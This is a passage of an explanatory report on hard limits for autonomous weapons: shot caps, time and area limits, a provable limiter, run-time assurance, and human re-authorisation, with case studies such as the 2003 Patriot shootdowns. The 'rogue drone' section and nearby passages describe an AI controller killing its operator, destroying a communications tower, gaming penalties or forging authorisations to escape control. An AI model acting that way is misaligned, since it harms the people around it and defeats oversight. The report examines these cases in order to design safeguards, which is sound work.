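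- Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon, for example with fences, warnings or a zone that civilian ships may not enter.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person watch the weapon and intervene.

At a workshop in 2019, the researchers tested these ideas on fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They concluded that no single combination suits every situation, but most need all three kinds. If one kind is weak, the others have to be stronger. When an enemy might jam the radio link, for example, the users can't count on supervision and need stricter limits on the weapon itself.

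Armies have tried to control the environment around landmines with fences and warning signs, but Boulanin and colleagues say these measures proved ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians.

Supervision poses a different problem because it requires many people. The report cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which a group of robots needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (such as a weapon), and one safety officer. By this formula, a fleet of 500 drones with one payload each would need 1,001 people. An army that wants autonomous drones to save personnel is unlikely to provide that many.

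The report recommends limits on time, area, targets and effects, but not a fixed cap on shots. The closest it comes is expecting users to know "the type and number of munitions" that a weapon can deliver in an attack. Scharre treats magazine size as a factor in risk but doesn't propose a cap either. The ICRC's proposed limit on "scale" could include the number of attacks. An ammunition cap is therefore best treated as a design option, not as the position of any of these sources.

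### What each limit does, and where it struggles

An ammunition cap has to define what counts as one shot. For a drone with missiles, one launch is an obvious unit. But an automatic gun that defends a ship fires dozens of rounds a second, so a cap of two rounds would make it useless. The cap would have to count bursts or targets instead. If it counts targets, it also has to limit how long the gun may fire at each one, or the gun could empty its magazine at a single target.

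Designers can set the cap physically or in software. A drone with room for only two missiles can't fire a third, whatever its software does. To get more, it has to return to people who can reload it, and they can decide whether to do so. A software counter is more flexible, because the same drone can carry eight missiles and need permission after every two, without flying home. But a counter can fail. For example, if it resets to zero when the computer restarts, a drone that keeps restarting has no cap. The counter is a hard limit only if the targeting software can't change or bypass it, which takes careful engineering. Designers could also combine the two approaches by loading eight missiles but connecting only two to the firing circuit.

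A limit on warhead size reduces the harm from each attack. It works well when most of the harm comes from the warhead itself, but a small explosion can set off a much larger one. If the drone at Zaporizhzhia had hit the propane tanks, the size of the fire would have depended little on the size of the warhead.

Time limits have a different advantage, because they make even the first wrong attack less likely. Suppose a drone searches a strip 1 kilometre wide at 100 kilometres per hour, in an area with two civilian vehicles per square kilometre. In an hour it passes about 200 of them. If it wrongly attacks 1 in 10,000, the chance of a wrong attack is about 2 per cent. Limiting the search to 15 minutes reduces this to about 0.5 per cent.

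A time limit also shortens the period over which the commander must predict what will happen on the ground. Boulanin and colleagues consider that an attack legally begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anyone in the area who fits its target profile. A commander who activates a weapon for 12 hours must therefore judge at the start whether its attacks will still be lawful 12 hours later.

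A time limit is hardest to apply at the moment it expires. If a one-hour limit expires when a drone is five seconds from its target, breaking off could send it into the house next door. But if the drone may finish any attack it has begun, it can operate for slightly longer than an hour. Designers could deal with this by forbidding new attacks in the last minute.

An area limit has a similar problem if it only restricts where a drone can fly. A drone carrying missiles with a range of 4 kilometres could stay inside the 5 by 3 kilometre rectangle from the earlier example and still hit a village outside it. The limit therefore has to apply to where the missile will land, with a margin for the explosion and for errors in aim. Boulanin and colleagues also suggest marking schools, hospitals and other protected places on the weapon's map as areas it may not strike, which requires an up-to-date map.

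Limits on target type are the hardest to make reliable. If an image recogniser decides what counts as a tank, a rule of "attack only tanks" is not a hard limit, because it depends on the same software whose failure it is meant to contain. A restriction built into the sensor is stronger. A seeker that responds only to radar signals can't lead a weapon to a person on foot who carries no transmitter, however badly its software fails. It could still lead the weapon to a fishing boat, because many civilian vessels carry navigation radar.

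The type of target matters even if the recogniser works perfectly. Boulanin and colleagues are less concerned about weapons that attack only warships or incoming missiles than about weapons that attack types of vehicle civilians also drive. For weapons that target people, they think limits on the weapon and its surroundings are unlikely to be enough, and a person would probably always have to supervise or control the weapon.

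A weapon can be built to self-destruct or self-deactivate when its permission ends. A self-destructing weapon blows itself up, which prevents anyone from finding and reusing it but is dangerous if it happens over a street. A self-deactivating weapon can no longer work, for example because its battery has run out. This is safer for people nearby at that moment, but it leaves explosives on the ground.

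A time limit can solve a problem that an ammunition cap doesn't. Scharre notes that a weapon that ignores commands can disrupt an army's operations without attacking anyone, like a "mad guard dog". Soldiers nearby may not know whether it has used up its shots, but if they know it will stop working by noon, they at least know how long to stay away.

### Mines that switch themselves off

States have already agreed on numerical limits for one kind of simple autonomous weapon, anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. The limits are in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the convention under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. Armies find it hard to record exactly where scattered mines land, so fences and warning signs are of limited use.

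The protocol requires manufacturers to design these mines so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Scattered mines that are not anti-personnel mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, need a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

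If an army scatters 1,000 activated anti-personnel mines, the rules allow up to 100 to remain unexploded after 30 days, but at most one to still work after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism fails that often, the backup has to disable at least 99 of the remaining 100. A battery is a good backup because it runs down without any command, so the mine loses power even if a faulty timer fails to set off the explosion. A second timer of the same design might fail for the same reason as the first.

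Field evidence suggests caution about manufacturers' figures. US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Information on U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* (2002), a report by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency. The Pentagon claimed a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, which would have left about 12 unexploded, but a contractor that cleared one part of Kuwait reported finding well over 1,000.

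The mines may still have met the protocol's later standard, which would have allowed up to 11,800 of them to remain unexploded after 30 days. Some may never have armed, and others may have had dead batteries. But people who clear a minefield have to treat every unexploded mine as live. The lesson for autonomous drones is that someone should measure how often the shut-off mechanism itself fails under field conditions.

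Many governments decided that these limits were not enough. A mine that lasts only 30 days can still kill a civilian during that time. The 1997 treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. The ICRC cites mines as an example of states moving from restricting a weapon to banning it because of its indiscriminate effects.

However, the United States, Russia and China accepted the protocol's limits but never joined the 1997 ban. Limits may therefore be easier to agree on than a prohibition, even if they protect fewer people. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict, and to limit the rest, with self-destruction or a similar mechanism where necessary.

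### Two objections to a cap

A cap does nothing to make the first shot right, which is the most obvious objection to caps, and sometimes the first shot matters most. Scharre describes an autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. If it fires at the other side's radar, it could start a war, and a cap of one missile would not prevent that. Governments that worry about this case need to keep such drones unarmed or out of the area.

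A cap also does little against isolated errors. Suppose 1 per cent of the attacks by the 500 drones are wrong, at random. If the drones fire all 4,000 missiles, about 40 attacks will be wrong. If each drone is capped at two missiles, they will make 1,000 attacks, of which about 10 will be wrong. The error rate is the same, and there are fewer errors only because there are fewer attacks. If people then renew the drones' permission until all the missiles are gone, they should expect about 40 wrong attacks in total.

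The objection shows that a cap can't replace testing or limits on time and area, but a cap still helps when errors repeat. If the drones start mistaking every bus for a troop carrier, people have a chance to notice after the first few attacks and refuse to renew permission.

Another objection is that armies will respond to a cap by sending more weapons. If each drone may attack only twice, a commander who wants 4,000 attacks can launch 2,000 drones instead of 500 that attack eight times each. Up to 4,000 attacks could still be wrong, so the cap would only have increased the number of drones used.

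The damage depends partly on when the drones are launched. A person decides on each launch, as Scharre notes of the Harpy, so people can stop launching when something goes wrong. If the commander sends 500 drones an hour and learns of the flaw before the second group leaves, the 500 already launched can make at most 1,000 wrong attacks. If all 2,000 leave together, the commander has no later launches to stop.

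A fleet cap answers the objection more directly, because a cap of 20 allows at most 20 attacks in total, whether the commander launches 500 drones or 2,000. The commander could still try to get round the cap by dividing the drones into ten "fleets" with 20 attacks each. To prevent this, the cap would have to cover all the drones that run the same software, since those could fail together.

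## Building a limit that the learned software cannot override

If a cap on shots is part of the targeting software, a fault that makes the weapon attack the wrong things may also disable the cap. Engineers can avoid this by putting the cap in a limiter, a small separate component between the targeting software and the firing circuit. The software can send any number of requests to fire, but the weapon fires only if the limiter closes the circuit. To prove that the cap holds, engineers then need to analyse only the limiter, whose rules can fit on a page, and not the complex targeting software.

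### A model limiter and its proof

Suppose a commander authorises a drone to fire k shots within a time T and inside a set area. The limiter stores the time of the last valid authorisation and a number n, its count of the shots since then. It follows four rules:

1. When a valid authorisation arrives, set n to 0 and restart the clock.
2. When the controller requests a shot, check that n is below k, that less than T has passed, and that the weapon is inside its area. If any check fails, keep the circuit open.
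3. If every check passes, add 1 to n in memory that survives a loss of power, and only then close the circuit for one shot.
4. Finish dealing with one message before starting on the next.

The drone leaves the factory with n equal to k, so it can't fire before its first authorisation.

If k is 2, the count has three possible values, the time has either run out or not, and the drone is either inside or outside its area. That makes 12 combinations, and the limiter allows a shot in only two of them. An engineer could check all 12 by hand.

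A proof by induction covers any value of k and any sequence of events. Let s be the number of shots the weapon has really fired since the last authorisation. The claim is that s is never more than n, and n is never more than k. This is true at the factory, where s is 0 and n is k. It remains true as long as no single event can make it false, and only a few kinds of event are possible:

- A new authorisation sets both s and n to 0.
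- A blocked request changes neither number.
- An approved request requires n to be below k, so n is at most k after the limiter adds 1. The shot then adds 1 to s, which still can't exceed n.
- A restart changes neither number, because n is in permanent memory.

So no more than k shots can follow any authorisation. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller behaves, so it holds however many requests the controller sends, even if someone retrains the controller or an enemy takes it over.

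The limiter counts each shot before firing it, so a power failure between the two steps leaves the weapon with one fewer shot available. If it fired first, the same failure would leave the shot uncounted and let the weapon fire one more than its cap allows. Without the fourth rule, two requests arriving together when n is 1 could both pass the check and produce a third shot under a cap of two.

### What the proof leaves out

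Topcu and colleagues want every safety argument to include an explicit account of what it does and doesn't guarantee. The limiter's proof guarantees nothing about the target, so a drone with a cap of two shots can still fire both at buses full of civilians.

The proof also assumes that any authorisation the limiter accepts is valid. The limiter can check a code, but not who sent it or whether that person considered the decision. An enemy could record an authorisation and resend it later, so each one needs a new serial number and a digital signature. An enemy who stole the signing key could still sign a false authorisation with a new serial number.

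The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, so that the circuit can't close in any other way and closing it once fires one shot. A short circuit or a sticking switch would let the weapon exceed the cap without breaking any of the four rules. A memory fault could do the same, since a count of 2 is stored in binary as 10, and changing the first digit turns it into 0. Designers can keep several copies of the count and block firing if the copies differ. The clock and the position sensor must also be accurate to within a known margin.

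These assumptions are much easier to test than a recogniser's accuracy. Testers know what conditions a switch will operate in. If it works 30,000 times without a failure in heat, cold and vibration, then by the 3/n rule its failure rate under those conditions is below about 1 in 10,000.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers use the same idea, called run-time assurance, to control aircraft, cars and robots. A simple component watches the system in operation and changes or replaces any command that would break a safety rule. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that this component doesn't depend on how the main controller works internally. Verifying the component therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the work when they update the controller. That removes much of the difficulty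 with retrained networks, although Hobbs and colleagues warn that designers still need some confidence in the main controller.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *S3A* (2012) describes as "using simplicity to control complexity". It has a main controller, which may be a neural network or a person, and a simpler backup controller. When a monitor detects an approaching violation, a switch hands control to the backup. Engineers have used Simplex in pacemakers, aircraft electronics and remote-controlled cars. The model limiter is a very simple case because its backup is to do nothing.

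A backup that has to fly an aircraft is harder to prove safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replaced that proof with checks during operation. Their system accepts a command only if the backup can produce a complete safe plan for what to do after it. If the backup cannot, the system carries out the last plan that passed the check. The researchers proved that this is safe within their model and applied it to groups of simulated F-16 fighters. The neural networks in control occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collided.

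Most such monitors protect a vehicle from crashing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor closer to one that would enforce a weapon's limits on area and number. It checks whether a high-level command would still let a car reach its checkpoints, keep out of restricted regions and stay within the remaining budget.

### Shielding a controller that learns

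A controller that learns by trial and error may try dangerous actions simply because it has not tried them before. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a "shield", a component that works out which actions are safe and blocks the others, both during and after training.

Suppose a drone uses one unit of battery per move and must always be able to get home. The shield allows a move only if the battery left afterwards will cover the distance home. With ten units left and home four moves away, the drone can fly outwards three times, which leaves seven units for a distance of seven. The shield blocks a fourth move outwards because it would leave six units for a distance of eight. That move would not itself cause a crash, but it would make a later one unavoidable.

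This works even if the drone has not been taught about batteries. However, a controller that has always trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the dangers the shield prevents, so removing the shield later could be unsafe.

The blocking component can also be learned. Xiang and colleagues describe a method in which a person watches a learning program and blocks its harmful actions. Once the person has classified enough examples, a second learned program takes over. It prevented harmful actions in the experiments, and this approach can handle dangers that nobody can write down as a rule. But the blocker has the same weakness as the controller, because its definition of "harmful" exists only as numbers fitted to examples.

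### Independence, fallback and time

All these designs rely on the safety component being independent of the controller. If the two share a processor, a program that takes over the controller may be able to rewrite the count. *S3A* describes a version of Simplex in which the safety controller and the switch run on a separate chip, and uses this separation to defend against malicious software in the main controller. A weapon's limiter would also need its own position sensor. If it got its position from the learned software, a fault in that software could make the drone appear to be inside the area when it was outside.

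They also need a safe fallback. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a car stopping and a fixed-wing aircraft circling, both of which can keep a system safe indefinitely. Limits can conflict when a vehicle has several. In their example, an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also to leave its permitted airspace. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the aircraft may pull up first and cross the boundary. The model limiter avoids such conflicts because holding fire satisfies the limits on shots, time and area together. Adding a self-destruct mechanism brings the problem back, since the drone may reach its time limit over a street.

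Finally, the fallback needs time to work. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't broken the rule against hitting the wall, but nothing can prevent the collision. As with the car at the stop sign, a monitor has to intervene while there is still room to brake. The limiter has an easier job because it acts before the shot, though it can do nothing about a missile already in the air.

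### A safety system with a record

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS, a system the US Air Force had begun fitting to its F-16s in 2014, then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

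Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. On the F-16 it uses one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots already knew it from training. The system hands back control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

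The designers had to keep the system from taking over too early as well as too late. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system takes over with less time than that to spare, an alert pilot would already have reacted, so the takeover isn't a nuisance. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

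The requirements for Auto GCAS rank "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. The pilot can switch it off, and it stays inactive if a system it depends on has failed. This makes sense when a pilot can fly the aircraft. But if a weapon's limiter failed and left the circuit closed, the learned controller could fire freely. The limiter's designers should therefore make every detected fault block firing, and give the controller no off switch. Soldiers might still want an off switch, especially if the limiter has blocked shots they needed.

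Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. That reliability is very good for a last resort that takes over after a pilot has failed. But if a weapon's limiter failed open 2 per cent of the time, about ten drones in a fleet of 500 would have no cap.

### Tests on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one of them flew close-range mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take control at any time. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the safety pilots never had to do so during the mock combat.

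These flights showed that a learned controller can handle a fighter at high speed, but the conditions were much simpler than war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A's set-up doesn't include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

In September 2024, researchers used the same aircraft to test a safety filter called Guardrails. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights with 14 tests, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. One test set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Others added an invisible boundary that the aircraft must not cross. In one of these, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits for about ten minutes. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and its boundary every time.

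Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with a safe one instead of switching suddenly between them. The safe command's share is close to zero when the aircraft is far from a limit and rises to one at the limit. Suppose the share is a half, the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second to the right, and the safe command is 20 degrees per second to the left. The aircraft then receives a command to roll right at 10 degrees per second. Mixing suits steering but not firing, because a weapon either fires or doesn't, so a limiter on firing has to switch between allowing the shot and blocking it.

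The filter did exceed one limit, as the measured force on the pilot went over the 4 g maximum by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited the force it commanded, but the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than Guardrails' simplified model predicted. The researchers say that a margin or a better model would solve this. A shot counter could have a similar flaw if it counted commands to fire and a faulty gun released two rounds for one command. Counting the rounds that leave the gun would reveal the error, but only after the extra round had been fired.

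The pilot in these tests was a person. The results are still encouraging for learned controllers, because the mathematics doesn't depend on who gives the commands and a pilot trying to break the rules is a demanding test. But a learned controller might find combinations of commands that a human pilot would not think to try, and these could matter wherever the model of the aircraft is inaccurate.

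### How nuclear weapons stay locked

Nuclear weapons designers have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s. Their goal, which they call "always/never", is a weapon that always works when a proper authority orders its use and never detonates otherwise. These two requirements conflict because every lock that prevents an unwanted explosion is one more part that can fail when someone needs the weapon.

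A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops had access to them. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes. The lock checks whether the authorisation is genuine, which the limiter's proof does not cover.

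A plane crash or a fire might send a stray current to a bomb's detonators, and a code lock isn't designed to prevent that. Since the 1970s, American designers have therefore surrounded the critical parts with an electrical barrier. The only ways through it are switches called strong links, which block current unless they receive a specific signal. One widely used signal is a sequence of 24 pulses of two types, so a random sequence of that length would match it about once in 17 million tries. A second strong link may respond to the forces of flight, which a bomb in storage doesn't experience.

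In a long fire, even a strong link would eventually melt or break. The designers therefore add weak links, which are parts the weapon needs to detonate. These fail at a lower temperature, so the fire disables the weapon before the strong link is damaged.

Designers could use both ideas in an autonomous weapon. The firing circuit could require a complex signal that only the limiter can produce, so that a stray voltage or a single software fault would not be enough to fire the weapon. The circuit could also depend on a part that fails before the limiter does, such as a switch that springs open when the limiter loses power.

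Locks also work only if their owners are willing to use them. Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, quotes the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who says that Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and missiles, generally resisted technical safeguards early in the Cold War. The command worried that they would make the weapons harder to use. It is often claimed, though the Air Force denies it, that the command set the launch code for its missiles to eight zeros. An army that dislikes its limiter could likewise set k to 1,000, and other states would find that hard to detect.

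### The rogue drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a conference in London about a drone that scored points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but whose human operator could forbid an attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from scoring points. He said that after it was retrained to lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

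News reports treated this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken, that it was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a test. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, although AI agents did exceed their authorised scope in several tests in 2026. The story is still useful for testing a design.

In the story, the drone can attack unless it receives an order not to, so silencing the operator gives it more freedom. With the model limiter, silencing the operator restricts the drone instead, because it needs a new authorisation after k shots and can't get one if the operator is dead or the tower is destroyed.

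The second lesson is that a penalty may not stop the drone from breaking the cap. Suppose the drone gains 10 points for each missile site and loses 50 for exceeding the cap. If breaking the cap lets it reach six more sites, it gains 60 points and loses 50, so training would favour breaking it. A larger penalty would fix this example, but the trainers would still have to foresee every way round the rule, and those in the story forgot the tower. They would also have to trust that the drone had learned what they meant to teach. The limiter works the same way whatever the controller has learned.

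With this limit, the drone can still destroy the tower if it has one shot left and the tower is within range. The commander should therefore set the area limit so that no missile fired under it can land on friendly forces.

A drone like this would also gain from forging an authorisation, so it must not have the means to create one. Digital signatures prevent this by using a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key, which creates signatures, and the limiter holds only the public key, which checks them. Even if the controller could read everything stored on the drone, it would not find the private key it needs to sign a message.

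### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, who argues that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, has designed a more ambitious filter. He calls it an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. When the robot's other software proposes an attack, the governor first checks it against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the force's own rules. It then checks that the robot's orders call for an attack on such a target. Finally, it looks for the combination of available weapon and aiming point that would harm civilians least, and blocks the attack if the expected harm is still too great.

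If this worked, it could prevent the first wrong attack, which no counter can do. In one of Arkin's simulated scenarios, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks an attack because of their location.

Engineers could verify much of the governor's code. They could prove, for example, that it never approves an attack when its records show a protected site at the target. But the records may be wrong. The governor can get a cemetery's position from a map, but it depends on a recogniser to establish that the people in it are fighters. If the recogniser labels a bus as a troop carrier, the governor will apply its rules for troop carriers to the bus. A second recogniser might catch some mistakes, but the two may well fail on the same inputs, as separately written programs can.

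Counting avoids this problem because the limiter keeps the count itself. It adds 1 to n whenever it allows a shot and doesn't have to interpret anything outside the weapon. The governor, by contrast, has to estimate civilian harm and weigh it against military advantage, and nobody has an exact rule for doing that.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects that the governor can contain only a finite list of rules, while a war produces more situations than anyone can program for. He fears that the governor would block so many lawful attacks that the weapon would become useless. The worry is reasonable, but the number of lawful attacks blocked would depend on how the rules are written, and he offers no measurements. For civilians, allowing an unlawful attack is worse than blocking a lawful one.

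A weapon could have both devices, with the governor checking each request before it reaches the limiter. The governor might reduce the number of wrong attacks, and if it failed completely, the limiter would still allow no more than k shots per authorisation. The limiter's proof applies to any stream of requests, including those an unreliable governor has approved.

Smith raises a subtler problem with filters that judge targets. A commander might order an attack on everything in an area and rely on software to spare whatever is unlawful to hit. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from a machine choosing the targets, even though formally a person has started the attack and the machine has only restricted it. Smith notes that the Harpy could be described either way. Commanders may also be more willing to order such an attack if they expect the software to remove the unlawful targets. A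 shot counter creates less of this temptation because it clearly doesn't judge whether targets are lawful.

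## Human re-authorisation after a set number of actions

After a limiter counts the last permitted shot, it keeps the firing circuit open so that the weapon can't fire until a person renews its permission, which is called re-authorisation. The person decides whether the weapon may continue choosing its own targets, but doesn't choose the next target.

Three other arrangements give a person some control over a weapon. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing, whether because the link is jammed or because the person is busy or asleep.

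| Arrangement | What the person decides | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | Whether to attack this target | The weapon never fires |
| Re-authorisation | Whether the weapon may make up to k more attacks | The weapon stops after k attacks at most |
| Supervision | Whether to stop the weapon | The weapon carries on |
| Approval at launch | Whether to send the weapon | The weapon carries on, and nobody can stop it |

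Even a cap of one attack differs from requiring a person to approve every attack, because the person sees what the weapon hit last time and permits one more without knowing what the next target will be.

### What should trigger a review

Counting attacks is the most direct trigger for re-authorisation, because it limits how many wrong attacks the weapon can make before a human reviews it. It also gives the reviewer recent targets to examine. But a drone that doesn't fire never reaches its cap, so it might circle for hours without review while farmers return to the fields below.

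A time trigger prompts a review even if the drone has attacked nothing. The reviewer can't tell much about whether the drone's recogniser works, but can check whether the area is still free of civilians. A change of area also calls for a review, because the commander's original judgement about civilians applied only to the old area.

Designers could also make the weapon request permission when it detects a new type of target or something unusual, so that a person is involved only when there is something to decide. However, if its network mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, which it already has permission to attack, the weapon will not make a request. A monitor for unusual images can also raise too many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the 200 vehicles that a drone passes in an hour, a fleet of 500 drones will trigger 1,000 needless reviews an hour.

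The count, the clock and the boundary are the best triggers to build into the limiter because none of them requires the weapon to interpret an image. The other two triggers can add stops, as long as they can't cancel those set off by the first three.

### What the reviewer needs

Scharre counts a person in the loop as a fail-safe only if that person has enough information to make a real decision and doesn't give "merely pro forma approval". For a renewal, most of this information concerns the attacks already made. The reviewer needs a picture of each target just before impact, the label the software gave it, and evidence of what the weapon hit. The reviewer also needs to know where the weapon is, what has changed in the area, and how many attacks the renewal would allow.

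In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini also want the machine's designers to give operators an explanation of why it is taking a particular action. That is difficult with a machine-learned recogniser. An output such as "Troop carrier, 94 per cent" doesn't show the reviewer whether the classification was based on the vehicle or on the mud on the road.

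How long a person needs depends on the decision. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E fired a missile at a suspected radar in Serbia and steered it using a camera in its nose. Scharre writes that the picture became clear 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The officer was following one missile and recognised a familiar shape. Someone reviewing two attacks by a machine first has to work out what the machine hit, and may have to wait for the smoke to clear.

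An attacking drone can often circle while a reviewer decides whether to renew its authorisation, so the decision need not be as rushed as one to shoot down an incoming missile. But commanders may still want quick answers. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, because AI reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

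### How much harm the reviews prevent

Suppose a drone has eight missiles and a cap of two, and every attack is wrong once its software fails. It makes two wrong attacks before the first review. If the reviewer misses the failure, it makes two more before the next review, and so on, with three reviews at most. If m is the chance that a reviewer misses the failure, the expected number of wrong attacks is:

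2 × (1 + m + m² + m³)

| Chance that each review catches the failure | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 3.75 |
| 10% | 6.9 |
| 0% | 8 |

Even a reviewer who catches the failure only half the time cuts the expected number of wrong attacks by more than half, but the cap is nearly useless if the reviewer almost always approves.

A lower cap doesn't necessarily help. If the drone needs renewal after every attack and the catch rate stays at 50 per cent, the expected number falls to about 2. But more frequent reviews may make people less careful. If the catch rate drops to 20 per cent, the expected number rises to about 4.2, which is worse than with a cap of two.

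The formula also assumes that the reviews are independent, so that missing a failure at one review doesn't make it more likely to be missed at the next. In practice, the same bad data may mislead every reviewer. Suppose half of all failures are obvious on the screen and reviewers always catch them, while the other half are invisible because the screen repeats the recogniser's wrong label. Reviewers still catch half of the failures at the first review, but they catch none of the rest later. The drone therefore makes two wrong attacks in half of the cases and eight in the other half, an average of five instead of 3.75. The chance that it fires all eight missiles rises from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2.

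Habit has a similar effect, because a person who refuses to renew the permission a third time would have to admit that the first two renewals may have been mistakes.

Failures may also be so rare that people stop expecting them. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did.

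A reviewer who refused every request would catch every failure, so an army that measures how often its reviewers catch failures also has to measure how often they stop a weapon that is working properly.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each attack, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against missiles that home in on radars.

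In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a missile heading for the battery's radar. The electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed, and the Patriot's crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The battery fired and killed both airmen. The British defence ministry found that the American troops were inexperienced, "heavily reliant on technology", and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the Tornado, The Register (2004) reported.

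Sources differ on how much control the crew had. Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator accepted the wrong label and authorised the shot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, calls the Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". If Scharre is right, a human already had to approve every attack, and that requirement didn't prevent this mistake.

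Commanders then introduced something close to re-authorisation. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". They apparently wanted a "second look" before each attack.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an attack, but his batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

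Investigators never fully explained why the missile homed in on that aircraft. Scharre suggests its seeker may have locked onto the nearest object. Hawley's earlier report instead says the Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile.

In this second case, the weapon did wait for a human decision. The safeguard failed because the person who gave permission either didn't know or had forgotten that it was permission to fire. Designers of a re-authorisation system should therefore keep "get ready" and "you may attack" as separate commands, and the screen should tell the person what the weapon will do immediately after they agree.

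### Why the crews trusted the machine

American Patriot units made 11 attacks in the war, nine on ballistic missiles and two on friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their attacks were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down one for roughly every 20,500. The Defense Science Board calculated that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. In its view, the Patriot's software and operating methods suited heavy missile attacks, which the crews did not face.

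The missile defence itself worked well. The U.S. Army (2004) said the Patriots destroyed all nine missiles they attacked, while the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. This record helps explain why the crews trusted the system, which was usually right about missiles.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, traces that trust back to the 1991 Gulf War. The Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles encouraged a culture of reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it detected, but the operators' training never covered this. Crews practised fixed drills instead of working through ambiguous cases. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003),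 control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

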